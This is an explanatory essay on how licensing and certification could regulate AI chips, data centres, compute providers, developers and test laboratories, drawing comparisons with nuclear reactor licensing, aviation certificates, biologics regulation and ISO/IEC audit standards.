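# Licensing and certification as ways to regulate AI compute, facilities and laboratories

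## What licences and certificates are, and what there is to regulate besides the AI model

Licensing and certification are long-established ways of controlling risky activities. A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. It usually comes with conditions, and the authority can revoke it. A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product, service, site or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments use both for aircraft, medicines and much else, and in recent years legislators, researchers and company executives have proposed one or the other for advanced AI.

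Most licensing proposals start from the AI model, the trained program itself. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues surveyed the American proposals of 2023 and found that most would require a licence before anyone deploys a model above some level of risk. Models are hard to regulate because there are so many of them and each is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 at the time of the survey, and Guha and colleagues thought that registering even a small share of them could overwhelm a regulator. Far fewer companies and buildings are involved in producing the most capable models, and a data centre takes much longer to build than a file takes to copy. This is much of the appeal of regulating the companies and buildings, either instead of the models or alongside them.

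### From chip to test laboratory

Specialised chips do the arithmetic needed to train advanced AI models, and a buyer legally barred from having them might still get them through a middleman. The chips are housed by the thousand in facilities, physical sites that are nearly always data centres. An intruder or dishonest employee there could copy a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and most of what a thief needs to run the model elsewhere. Many facilities belong to compute providers, companies that supply large-scale computing power to others, usually as a cloud service. A provider could rent the computing power to train a dangerous model to a customer whose identity it never checked.

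The customer may be an AI developer, a company or institute that trains models. It could produce a model with dangerous abilities and fail to notice, or notice and carry on because a rival is close behind. Deployment comes next: the developer, or someone else who holds the model, makes it available for use, inside a company or to the public. With weak safeguards at that point, the model's dangerous abilities are open to any user who asks. Finally there is the test laboratory, which tests AI systems or hardware for someone else's decision, say a regulator's, and which could pass an unsafe system out of incompetence or because the developer pays its fees. (Journalists often call AI developers "labs". A test laboratory is a different thing, and the two need different rules.)

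One firm can hold several of these positions at once. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power, trains models and deploys them. A rule that applies to Google is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these activities it covers.

Rules for chips and facilities also need a unit of measurement, and there are two that are easy to mix up. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine performs per second. Multiplying three pairs of numbers and adding up the results takes three multiplications and two additions, so 5 FLOP; a machine that runs at 1 FLOP/s needs five seconds for it. At the scale that matters here, 10,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each give a facility a capacity of 10^19 FLOP/s. Running flat out for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, they get through 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. (Real facilities fall well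 short of flat out.)

A threshold in FLOP applies to a piece of work, such as one training run, while a threshold in FLOP/s applies to a machine or a site. A developer could stay under a capacity limit by using a tenth of the chips and doing the same work in 1,000 days instead of 100. Chip designers can also work around limits. Guha and colleagues recount that when the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower ones that fell below the limit.

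### Why a certificate suits a kettle better than a data centre

Certification developed around manufactured goods. In product certification, a certifier judges a design or a sample, and people take the result to hold for every copy. If a company wants to sell a million kettles, for example, the certifier tests a few against a safety standard, and the certificate covers them all because they share one design and one production line. *Conformity assessment* (2013), a set of guidelines from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes the usual sequence. Buyers or society worry about some property of a product, a standard specifies the property, and the supplier has to show that the product has it. Sometimes the supplier's own statement is enough, but in other cases the user or a regulator insists on an assessment by an impartial outsider.

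Even with kettles, certifiers need to check that later copies conform as the tested sample did. European Accreditation (2020), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, quotes the rule for one common type of scheme. After issuing the first certificate, the certifier keeps taking samples from the factory, the market or both to check that new items still conform. It also periodically assesses the production process or audits the management system. This follow-up is cheap and informative because there is a steady supply of nearly identical items to test.

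The weights of a finished AI model fit this logic rather well, since every copy is exact, but the things around the model don't. An inspection of a data centre shows only its condition on that day. The next day the operator may install different chips, take on a new customer or lose its head of security, without meaning to evade the certifier. A cloud service changes whenever its provider updates the software. A company can keep its name and its certificate through a reorganisation that dissolves the team whose work earned the certificate. In each case the certifier has no further copies to sample, only the same facility, service or company at a later date, and has to find out whether it has changed in ways that matter for the certificate.

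In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) conclude from management research that assessment should be continuous and that qualified, independent assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the applicant gives them. They also distinguish properties that outsiders can detect with enough observation, such as bias in a system's outputs, from "Potemkin attributes" that outsiders cannot detect, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system before release. Much of what matters about a site or an organisation is also hidden from outsiders, so the certifier has to inspect it from the inside more than once.

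Certifying a site or a company can still be reasonable. Certifiers do it all the time, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, exists for this purpose. The 2013 guidelines already allow "product" to mean a service or a process, and a draft revision, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), extends them to all kinds of schemes, with separate annexes on management systems, persons and accreditation. But it would be a mistake to assume, as with kettles, that one good test covers everything that follows.

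### What the words mean in the source texts

The standard vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), known by its number, ISO/IEC 17000. It began as a handful of terms for the certification of manufactured goods and now applies to any "object", including services, installations and organisations. Its definition of certification has two parts. There must be an attestation, a statement that the object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements, and the attestation must come from a third party, someone independent of the provider and with no interest as a user. A company that vouches for itself has made a declaration. (Usage elsewhere is looser: Cihon and colleagues speak of "self-certification".)

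Accreditation is a third-party attestation that a certifier or test laboratory, such as one that tests kettles, is competent, impartial and consistent in its assessments. The accrediting body need not be part of the state, since in the ISO/IEC vocabulary its authority can also come from contracts or market acceptance.

These definitions do not make anything lawful or unlawful. According to the standard, an attestation does not by itself provide legal guarantees. Permission has a separate term, "approval". Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Approval can be based on a certificate, but issuing a certificate and granting approval are separate acts.

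In the United States Code, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" very broadly. The definition includes an agency's permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". It covers only agencies, so a federal agency's certificate can be a licence in law but a private certifier's cannot. The ISO/IEC vocabulary, by contrast, classes regulators who protect consumers among the bodies that represent users. This makes their checks second-party checks, and the vocabulary has no term for a second-party attestation. On a strict reading, a safety regulator's certificate may therefore be a licence under the American statute but fall outside "certification" under the international standard.

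A third set of definitions comes from economics. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, distinguished three levels of control over occupations:

- Under registration, people must put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to do so.
- Under certification, an agency vouches for a person's skill but may not stop uncertified people from practising.
- Under licensing, anyone who practises without the authority's permission faces a fine or jail.

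Friedman used accountancy to show how certification can turn into licensing. In most American states anybody could work as an accountant, and only those who passed a test could use the title "certified public accountant". But many states were reserving more and more tasks for holders of the title, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. Friedman expected this to happen nearly everywhere, because members of a trade care far more about its rules than customers do and will press for rules that keep newcomers out.

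Friedman preferred certification to licensing because, if the problem is that customers can't judge quality, a certificate tells them what they need to know, and those who still choose an uncertified practitioner are to blame for the result. This reasoning works when the customer bears the harm. Friedman conceded that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic among people who never chose him, and he counted that as the main respectable argument for licensing, though a few paragraphs later he could hardly see any case where licensing was better than certification. Several of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with its help, would also fall on people who never chose the developer, and a certificate that the developer's customers are free to ignore gives those people little protection.

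Registration provides even less assurance, because the authority does not judge the applicant's merits, but it does let a government know who is operating. It also needs enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. It found that almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, despite possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day, and that officials had avoided punishing anyone.

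### Three questions to ask of any document

A document's name does not reliably show whether it is a licence or a certificate. American pesticide makers must obtain a "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency grants it only after weighing the product's costs and benefits, so it is effectively a licence, as Guha and colleagues point out. It is safer to classify a document by whether it is unlawful to operate without it, who issues it, and who can withdraw it and how fast.

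| Document | Unlawful to operate without it? | Who issues it? | Who can withdraw it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Yes | A public authority | A court or the authority, at once in serious cases |
| Voluntary electrical safety mark, such as Germany's GS mark | No | A certification body, usually private | The same body, under its contract with the manufacturer |
| MOT certificate, from Britain's annual roadworthiness test | Yes, for most cars over three years old | An authorised garage, usually private | Rarely anyone; it runs out after a year |
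| Air operator's certificate | Yes, for an airline | The national aviation authority | The authority, at once if safety demands it |

Driving licences and safety marks are simple examples of licences and certificates. If a certification body withdraws its safety mark from a lamp, the manufacturer loses a selling point but may still sell the lamp, as long as it complies with general law.

The MOT certificate for cars is a form of certification that the law has made compulsory, with private garages judging whether each car passes. It shows only that the car passed on the day of the test, and it remains formally valid if the brakes fail a month later. Police officers and government examiners can take a dangerous car off the road, but they need a separate legal power to do so. Similarly, if a data centre's only document were an annual certificate, it would remain valid if the site became unsafe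 during the year, and officials would need a separate legal power to intervene.

Compulsory licensing can also give a private body control over who enters a profession. When Friedman wrote, almost every American state required doctors to have a licence, and to get one they had to have graduated from an approved medical school. The list of approved schools was in practice the one kept by a council of the American Medical Association, the doctors' own organisation. During the Depression the council wrote to the schools saying they were admitting too many students, and within a year or two every school had cut its numbers. Friedman took this as strong presumptive evidence of the council's power. The Depression might have reduced student numbers anyway, but the legal structure he described did give the council that kind of power over the schools.

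The air operator's certificate works as a licence, despite its name. A public authority grants it and can take it away, and an airline cannot lawfully fly paying passengers without it. It also covers an organisation whose crews and aircraft change all the time, so it resembles an AI facility's licence more closely than the kettle's certificate does.

The last question, about speed, tends to get the least attention. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the body that issued a certificate suspends or withdraws it. For a federal licence in the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 558) normally requires the agency to give the holder written notice of the facts against it, and a chance to show or achieve compliance, before beginning proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires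 it. An AI regulator would rely on that exception in an emergency, and could expect to defend its use in court afterwards. Waiting for a licence to expire may not be faster. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides, so a one-year federal licence for a data centre would not lapse while the regulator considered the application.

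## How a licence to operate a facility works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian reactors in the United States, can certify a reactor design once for use anywhere in the country, but each site where a company wants to build that design still needs its own licence. The AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, has been through the whole process. Southern Nuclear, the nuclear subsidiary of an electricity company, built two AP1000s as Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle power station in Georgia.

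### What the design certificate settles

In the United States, the NRC certifies a finished reactor design by writing its approval into federal rules, as the NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) explains. The certificate doesn't permit anyone to build or run a reactor, but a company applying for a site licence can cite it and skip the questions the NRC has already answered, leaving mainly those that depend on the site. A company may also propose an uncertified design, but then the NRC has to review the design as well.

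Westinghouse applied for certification of its AP1000 reactor design in March 2002. The NRC handles such applications in two stages. In the first, its staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, reviewed the engineering, and the staff published their safety report in September 2004. The second stage turned the approval into a rule, the NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006), which took effect on 27 February 2006. The process took almost four years, including about 17 months after the safety report was published.

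The certificate also moved the burden of proof. Before 2006 Westinghouse had to convince the NRC that the design was safe. Since then the NRC has needed one of a few listed reasons to change the certificate, such as that the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, and it must give notice and invite comments first. This reassures companies that invest in the design, but it makes mistakes slower to correct. (For a safety problem at one plant, the NRC can issue an order to that plant.)

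The NRC originally made certificates last 15 years so that operating experience would accumulate before renewal. But reactors took longer to build than the rule's drafters expected. According to the NRC's *Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (2026), the agency extended the AP1000 certificate by five years in 2021, and the first American AP1000 entered service only in 2023. Two other designs lost their certificates because nobody applied in time to renew them. In 2025 the NRC raised the term to 40 years because it judged that renewing a certificate without new operating experience cost money and added nothing to safety. It estimated savings of $56.7 million over 65 years, shared about equally between the agency and the industry. The AP1000's certificate now runs to 2046.

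Westinghouse asked the NRC to renew its AP1000 design certificate for 40 years and to update the design to match Vogtle as built. The NRC (2026) called this the first revision of a certified American design based on real construction and operation. Companies may normally apply for renewal only 12 to 36 months before expiry, so Westinghouse first needed an exemption (Dalton, 2026, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*). In October 2026 the NRC announced that it had renewed the certificate until 2066. In December it withdrew the renewal because of an adverse comment on a companion proposal (EconoTimes, 2026, *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*).

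One comment can have this effect because the NRC uses a faster process for rules it considers uncontroversial, and it must withdraw such a rule and respond if it receives a significant objection. The NRC may still renew the certificate. For now, a company that wants to copy Vogtle as built may have to seek approval for changes the NRC has already examined.

### The site licence, from prohibition to revocation

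A licence matters only because the law prohibits operating without one, as the Atomic Energy Act does for reactors. To enforce that prohibition, the government has to prove that someone broke it, so it must know that the facility exists and what happens inside. Reactors are hard to hide, and their fuel gives the government a second point of control. The NRC licence for Vogtle Unit 3, for example, gives separate permissions to receive fuel and to use it. Large data centres are also easy to find, but from the outside, one used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to stream films.

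An applicant has to make the case for its own facility. The regulator first checks only whether the application is complete enough to review. For Westinghouse's design application, this check took from March to June 2002, according to the NRC (2006). Southern Nuclear applied for the Vogtle licence in March 2008. It reduced the scope of the main review by obtaining a separate early site permit for the location in August 2009, which the NRC amended three times in 2010, and by relying on the AP1000 certificate for the reactor.

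A certificate saves work at the site only to the extent that the design has stopped changing, and the AP1000's certificate was still being amended while the NRC reviewed the Vogtle application. The *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* dealt with the impact of a large airliner and filled in details that the original had left for later. The NRC published it on 30 December 2011, about six weeks before deciding on the site.

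During the review, the applicant must show that the plant will adequately protect the public. Opponents who want a hearing must first raise a specific, supported objection. This step is the hardest for the regulator, which must know enough engineering to notice what the applicant has overlooked. In February 2012 the NRC's commissioners voted 4–1 to grant the licence (Scheele 2012, *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*). The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which had happened three years into the review, before it operated. ENR's *Measuring the Significance of A New Nuclear Powerplant License* reported that environmental groups planned to ask a court to stop construction for similar reasons. An appeals court rejected their challenge in 2013.

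The licence allows Southern Nuclear to operate the plant, while the companies that own it may possess it but not operate it. Southern Nuclear could not use fuel in Unit 3 until the NRC had confirmed that the finished plant met 398 requirements, each with an inspection, test or analysis and a criterion for passing it, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation*. NS Energy reported 364 requirements for Unit 4. The licensee has to show that it meets each requirement, and the regulator has to know whether the building matches the approved drawings.

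This arrangement replaced one in which a company obtained a construction licence first and an operating licence years later. ENR notes that the older system often led to compulsory changes during construction. With a combined licence, Southern Nuclear knew in 2012 what it would have to demonstrate a decade later.

After the plant starts up, much of the burden of proof passes to the regulator. The operator must keep records and admit inspectors, but an inspector who suspects a violation has to find evidence of it. That requires up-to-date knowledge of the plant, which the NRC gets partly by stationing inspectors permanently at each plant.

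An operator has to justify the changes it wants to make. The NRC approved nearly 200 amendments to the Vogtle licences during construction and start-up, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). Some changes need no approval, and the rules for each certified design set out how to identify them. The process can be very formal. For example, one rule allowed licence applicants to request a certain amendment but left out companies that already held a licence, so Southern Nuclear needed an exemption to make the request, according to an NRC notice (2026).

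Two reactors built to a certified design needed nearly 200 amendments, and a data centre changes far more often than a reactor does. If every change needed approval, a regulator would receive more requests than it could handle. A workable licence for a data centre would have to specify which changes need approval in advance, which need only a notice and which the operator can make freely.

The regulator has to justify suspending or revoking a licence, often quickly and with incomplete information. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner kept its licence but could not restart the plant without the NRC's agreement, which took about two years to get. Suspension is powerful because, once the regulator has enough evidence to stop a plant, the operator has to show that it is fit to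 start again.

Revoking a licence is more drastic and, for a reactor, less useful than it sounds. The fuel stays hot and radioactive after the owner loses the licence, so someone competent still has to look after it. A data centre's operator can switch it off within hours, but the customers who rely on it make revocation difficult.

### Evidence that inspections reduce harm

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit places that have just had an accident or a complaint. Such places often improve anyway, because the bad year was partly bad luck. Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012) by using a programme in which California's workplace safety agency chose some of its targets at random.

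The programme covered industries with high injury rates, and the study used inspections from 1996 to 2006. Levine and colleagues compared 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers detected no damage to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

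This is unusually good evidence, but it measures the effect of inspection, not licensing. The study compared inspected and uninspected firms under the same law, and none of them needed a safety licence to open, so it can't show whether a prohibition, an application and a review would have added anything. Nobody could run the same trial on reactor meltdowns or the theft of an AI model's weights, which, unlike workplace injuries, are too rare to compare between groups. The more modest lesson for licensing is that an inspector's visit can change what happens inside a workplace, even when the rules stay the same.

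### British nuclear sites and American airlines

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, grants each site licence to a particular company for a particular site, and attaches the same 36 conditions to every licence. Many of the conditions require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, emergencies or modifications to the plant. The company has to write and defend its arrangements, and the regulator judges whether they are adequate. This approach lets the conditions stay short and apply to very different sites, but the regulator needs inspectors with enough experience to judge each company's arrangements.

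Two of the conditions deal with problems that a certificate handles badly. Condition 36 requires the company to control changes to its organisation that could affect safety. Condition 31 lets the regulator order a particular operation to shut down without revoking the licence for the whole site. British law also addresses leftover fuel by keeping a company that loses its licence responsible for the site until the regulator is satisfied that the radiation danger has ended.

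Britain also reviews a reactor's design separately from its site. Its regulators accepted the AP1000 design in 2017 after a voluntary assessment, but no company has built an AP1000 there.

Aviation divides approval further. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote the Federal Aviation Administration's definitions of two certificates. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and its parts, and a production certificate approves the manufacture of duplicates. An airline also needs an air operator's certificate, because a safely designed plane can still be dangerous if the airline operates it carelessly.

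Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and the airline that flies it in separate documents, so they can suspend one without the other. When a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the airline stop flying for several months, while other airlines went on using the same type of plane, the DC-9. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA grounded that type of plane, and airlines kept flying their others. If one document had covered both the aircraft and the airline, the regulator would have had to stop too much or too little. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, borrows mainly from the type certificate, which covers the design but not the organisation that uses it.

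### Why American biologics lost their separate factory licence

Licensing a facility separately from its products isn't always an improvement. In 1901 a contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and the next year Congress required makers of biologics (medicines made from living things, such as vaccines and antitoxins) to hold a licence. Under the system that grew from this law, a company needed an establishment licence for the factory and a product licence for each medicine.

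Regulators focused on the factory because early biologics were complicated mixtures drawn from animals, and no laboratory test could fully establish what was in a vial. The best available assurance was that a clean, well-run factory had made each batch the same way.

By the 1990s this reason had weakened. Companies were using genetic engineering to make purer products, and better tests could identify what those products contained. Much of the paperwork for the factory licence repeated what the product licence required. The factory licence also pushed small companies to commit to a factory early, when they might have preferred to hire another manufacturer. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration dropped the separate factory licence for a group of well-understood biotechnology products, and in 1997 Congress replaced the two licences with a single one for all biologics.

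To get the single licence, a company must still show that its facility meets standards that keep the product safe, pure and potent, and must agree to inspections. The merger therefore suggests that a separate facility licence is wasteful when the government checks the facility only to ensure the product's quality, but it doesn't show that the checks themselves are unnecessary.

Nuclear sites are different because much of the danger comes from the site itself, including its location, operators and stock of fuel. Data centres are more like nuclear sites when the worry is that someone will steal a model's weights or use the chips for a forbidden training run, because testing a finished model would reveal neither.

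### Delay, expertise, incumbents and dependence

The most common complaint about licences is delay. The industry praised the NRC for its speed in issuing Vogtle's licence, which took just under 48 months. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), he noted in the order that the government had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

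The NRC has since changed how it licenses reactors. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a reactor licence that relies more on risk calculations (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). It proposed a 553-page overhaul of its main licensing rules in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In the autumn it completed a rule that sets deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, which the NRC says often took years. Hearings will also begin while staff are still reviewing the application (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026).

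Most of the wait for Vogtle's first new reactor was for construction. The reactor entered service more than 11 years after the NRC granted the licence, and the project's cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The NRC was still approving amendments during construction, so delays from licensing and construction are hard to separate completely, but a faster initial review could have saved at most four of the fifteen years.

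Even the new timetable might be too slow for AI. Developers replace their leading models several times in 18 months, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may not keep up. This is a serious objection to licensing each model, but a weaker one to licensing data centres. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so much of the review could happen during construction.

Speed also depends on having enough people who understand the technology, and the NRC has been losing them. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. In November the NRC published a rule limiting its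 expert safety committee to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

The agency says its safety standards have not changed. But a standard protects people only if someone can tell whether an applicant meets it. A regulator with short deadlines and few experts will tend to rely on what the applicant tells it. An AI regulator would face this problem from the start, because AI developers employ most of the people who understand the most advanced systems.

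Licences can also protect established companies. Friedman's doctors did this by influencing who could enter the profession, but it can happen without lobbying. Under the new hearing rule, an application that uses a certified reactor design can go on the 12-month track, while one without a certified design or similar approval normally goes on the 18-month track, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The difference is reasonable because the NRC has less to examine, but it also gives Westinghouse an advantage over a newcomer with a better but unfamiliar reactor, and the 40-year certificate prolongs that advantage. The old factory licence for biologics similarly favoured companies that could afford a factory.

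Finally, a regulator may hesitate to use its power when many people depend on the licensee. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that the owner would inspect the reactor for cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the owner financial harm, although the agency's chairman disputed this.

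The delay at Davis-Besse was about six weeks, even though the grid had other plants. A large cloud company may have hospitals, banks and government departments among its customers, so closing one of its data centres could harm people who have nothing to do with AI training. If the regulator can only close the site or do nothing, it will probably wait too long to act. Britain's power to stop one operation suggests a better design, in which the regulator could halt a training run and leave the hospitals' computers on. To do that, it would need to know which chips were doing which work.

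## How certification works for a site, a service or an organisation

A certifier can examine a company, publish a conclusion and later withdraw it, but it cannot stop a training run, and the company may keep working throughout. Whether certification makes anyone safer depends on how accurate the conclusion is and on whether customers, insurers or governments act on it.

### From application to surveillance audit

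A scheme owner first writes the requirements and the rules for checking that they are met. The owner may be a government, an industry association or a standards body such as ISO. Schemes for organisations usually cover a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality or information security. Certifiers of management systems follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), from the American accreditation body IAS, summarises the procedure.

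An AI developer applying for certification tells the certifier which parts of its work it wants certified (the scope) and describes its sites, processes, staff, legal obligations and outsourced work, such as rented computing power. A developer that runs a public chatbot could apply for the chatbot's customer support alone and leave out the team that trains the models. The auditors must report whether the scope is appropriate, so they could object, but narrow scopes can be legitimate. A visitor who sees only a badge on the developer's website won't know what the certificate covers.

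The certifier checks that it has the expertise for the job and may turn it down. If it accepts, it names its auditors, and the developer can object to any of them for a good reason. The two sides agree the dates in advance.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the developer is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they visit the site, interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether people do what the documents describe. For example, if the developer's policy calls for a safety review before every model release, the auditors look for the policy in stage 1 and for completed reviews in stage 2.

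Auditors can't read every record, so they take samples, and their report must include a disclaimer about this. Sampling usually finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a developer has 500 release records and the auditors pick 20 at random. The chance that they miss every faulty record is about 1% if 100 are faulty, but about 81% if only five are. Missing a few faulty records would be tolerable for expense claims, but a single careless review of a dangerous model could do great harm.

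Certifiers may also visit only a sample of sites, provided the sites do the same work. For example, they could visit just one of two customer support offices, but that visit could not replace one to the office that trains the models.

When the auditors find that the developer has not met a requirement, they record the requirement and the evidence. The developer has to work out the cause and fix it. The auditors may not propose a solution, since they might later have to judge their own advice. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. By then, the developer must have fixed any serious failures and have a plan for fixing minor ones. If the certifier cannot confirm within six months of the stage 2 visit that the developer has fixed a serious failure, it has to repeat stage 2.

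The certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier returns at least once each calendar year for an on-site surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system. The auditors look at complaints, earlier failures and anything that has changed. In the third year they carry out a recertification audit. Some certifiers had been issuing certificates for one year at a time, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit, but European Accreditation ruled in March 2026 that a certificate must show the three-year cycle.

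The certifier can visit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint or a significant change. If the developer refuses regular audits or stops meeting the requirements, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the developer still doesn't fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing parts from its scope.

### Who checks the certifier

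In most fields anyone can set up a company and sell certificates. Accreditation helps buyers identify competent certifiers. An accreditation body examines a certifier's files, watches its auditors at work, and then keeps it under surveillance, much as the certifier does with its own clients. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and review one another across borders. Accreditation makes a certifier's work more reliable, but normally only the certifier has examined the client in any depth.

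Accreditation bodies use different standards for different kinds of assessor:

| Standard | Who follows it | What the resulting document attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A named product, process or service meets stated requirements | Whether the requirements are strict enough, and anything outside them |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation runs a management system that meets a stated standard | Whether its products are safe and its conduct lawful |
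| ISO/IEC 17025 | Test and calibration laboratories | The laboratory is competent to carry out the tests on a list | Whether the things it tests are good enough, and its skill at other tests |

The document is the client's certificate in the first two rows and the laboratory's own accreditation in the last. A company's certificate usually gives the number of the standard the company meets, so a developer might hold a certificate "to 42001" from a certifier accredited "to 17021-1".

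A certifier evaluating a chatbot under ISO/IEC 17065 would assess the chatbot itself, and would have to decide whether the certificate remains valid when the developer updates the model. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier would examine how the developer manages such updates. A test laboratory with suitable accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 could measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but someone else would decide whether that rate is acceptable.

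A management system certificate is better suited to changing software, because an organisation's routines tend to outlast any one version, but it provides less information about each version. It also provides less legal assurance than people may expect. Auditors consider whether the system can keep the client within the law, but, as IAS notes, their work is "not a legal compliance audit".

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

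ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management system approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI work and how that work affects people, decide how to treat those risks, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality and reporting of concerns, and the organisation may leave out any control if it can justify doing so. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

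Certifiers were already selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when ISO/IEC (2025) published 42006, the standard for those who issue them, in July 2025. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and is meant for certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, this "new certification market" needs its own rules on auditors' competence (*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

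To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft of 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars a certifier from advising its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Its staff may teach public courses if they stick to generic, publicly available information. During an audit, they may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific fix.

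The rules on competence leave more to the certifier's judgement. Its staff need to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's business, though a team can pool its knowledge. But the certifier decides how deep the knowledge must go. This may work for a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, because many people understand the technology. It is riskier for the most advanced AI developers, because a certifier would find experts as hard to hire as a regulator would, and without them it may not realise how much it is missing.

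Under the draft, the length of an audit depends partly on how many people at the client work on AI, and can then be adjusted. Headcount is a sensible guide to how many interviews the auditors need to do, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger. A small team can train a very capable model, so the adjustments matter a good deal.

### Why a certified developer may have an unsafe model

Auditors look for evidence that the developer has a process for finding and treating risks, and follows it. They don't test the model itself. Suppose a developer's staff run a weak test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, conclude that the risk is low, record their reasoning and get a manager's signature. An auditor may find every record in order, and the certificate would then be accurate even if the model was dangerous.

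The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although 42001 requires it to consider how its systems affect individuals and society. If two developers released equally dangerous models, and one had judged the danger tolerable while the other had not noticed it, the first would have the better claim to a certificate.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is wrong because the organisation does not meet the requirements. In "means-ends decoupling", the organisation meets the requirements, but doing so does not achieve the scheme's purpose. The developer with the weak test is an example of means-ends decoupling, and a more thorough audit against the same requirements might not help.

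One remedy is to combine certificates. According to ISO/IEC, a scheme for certifying an AI product or service under 17065 can draw on the developer's 42001 certificate to avoid checking the same thing twice. The product certifier would then examine the system itself and rely on the 42001 certificate for the developer's management. Such a scheme would still need a working test for dangerous abilities.

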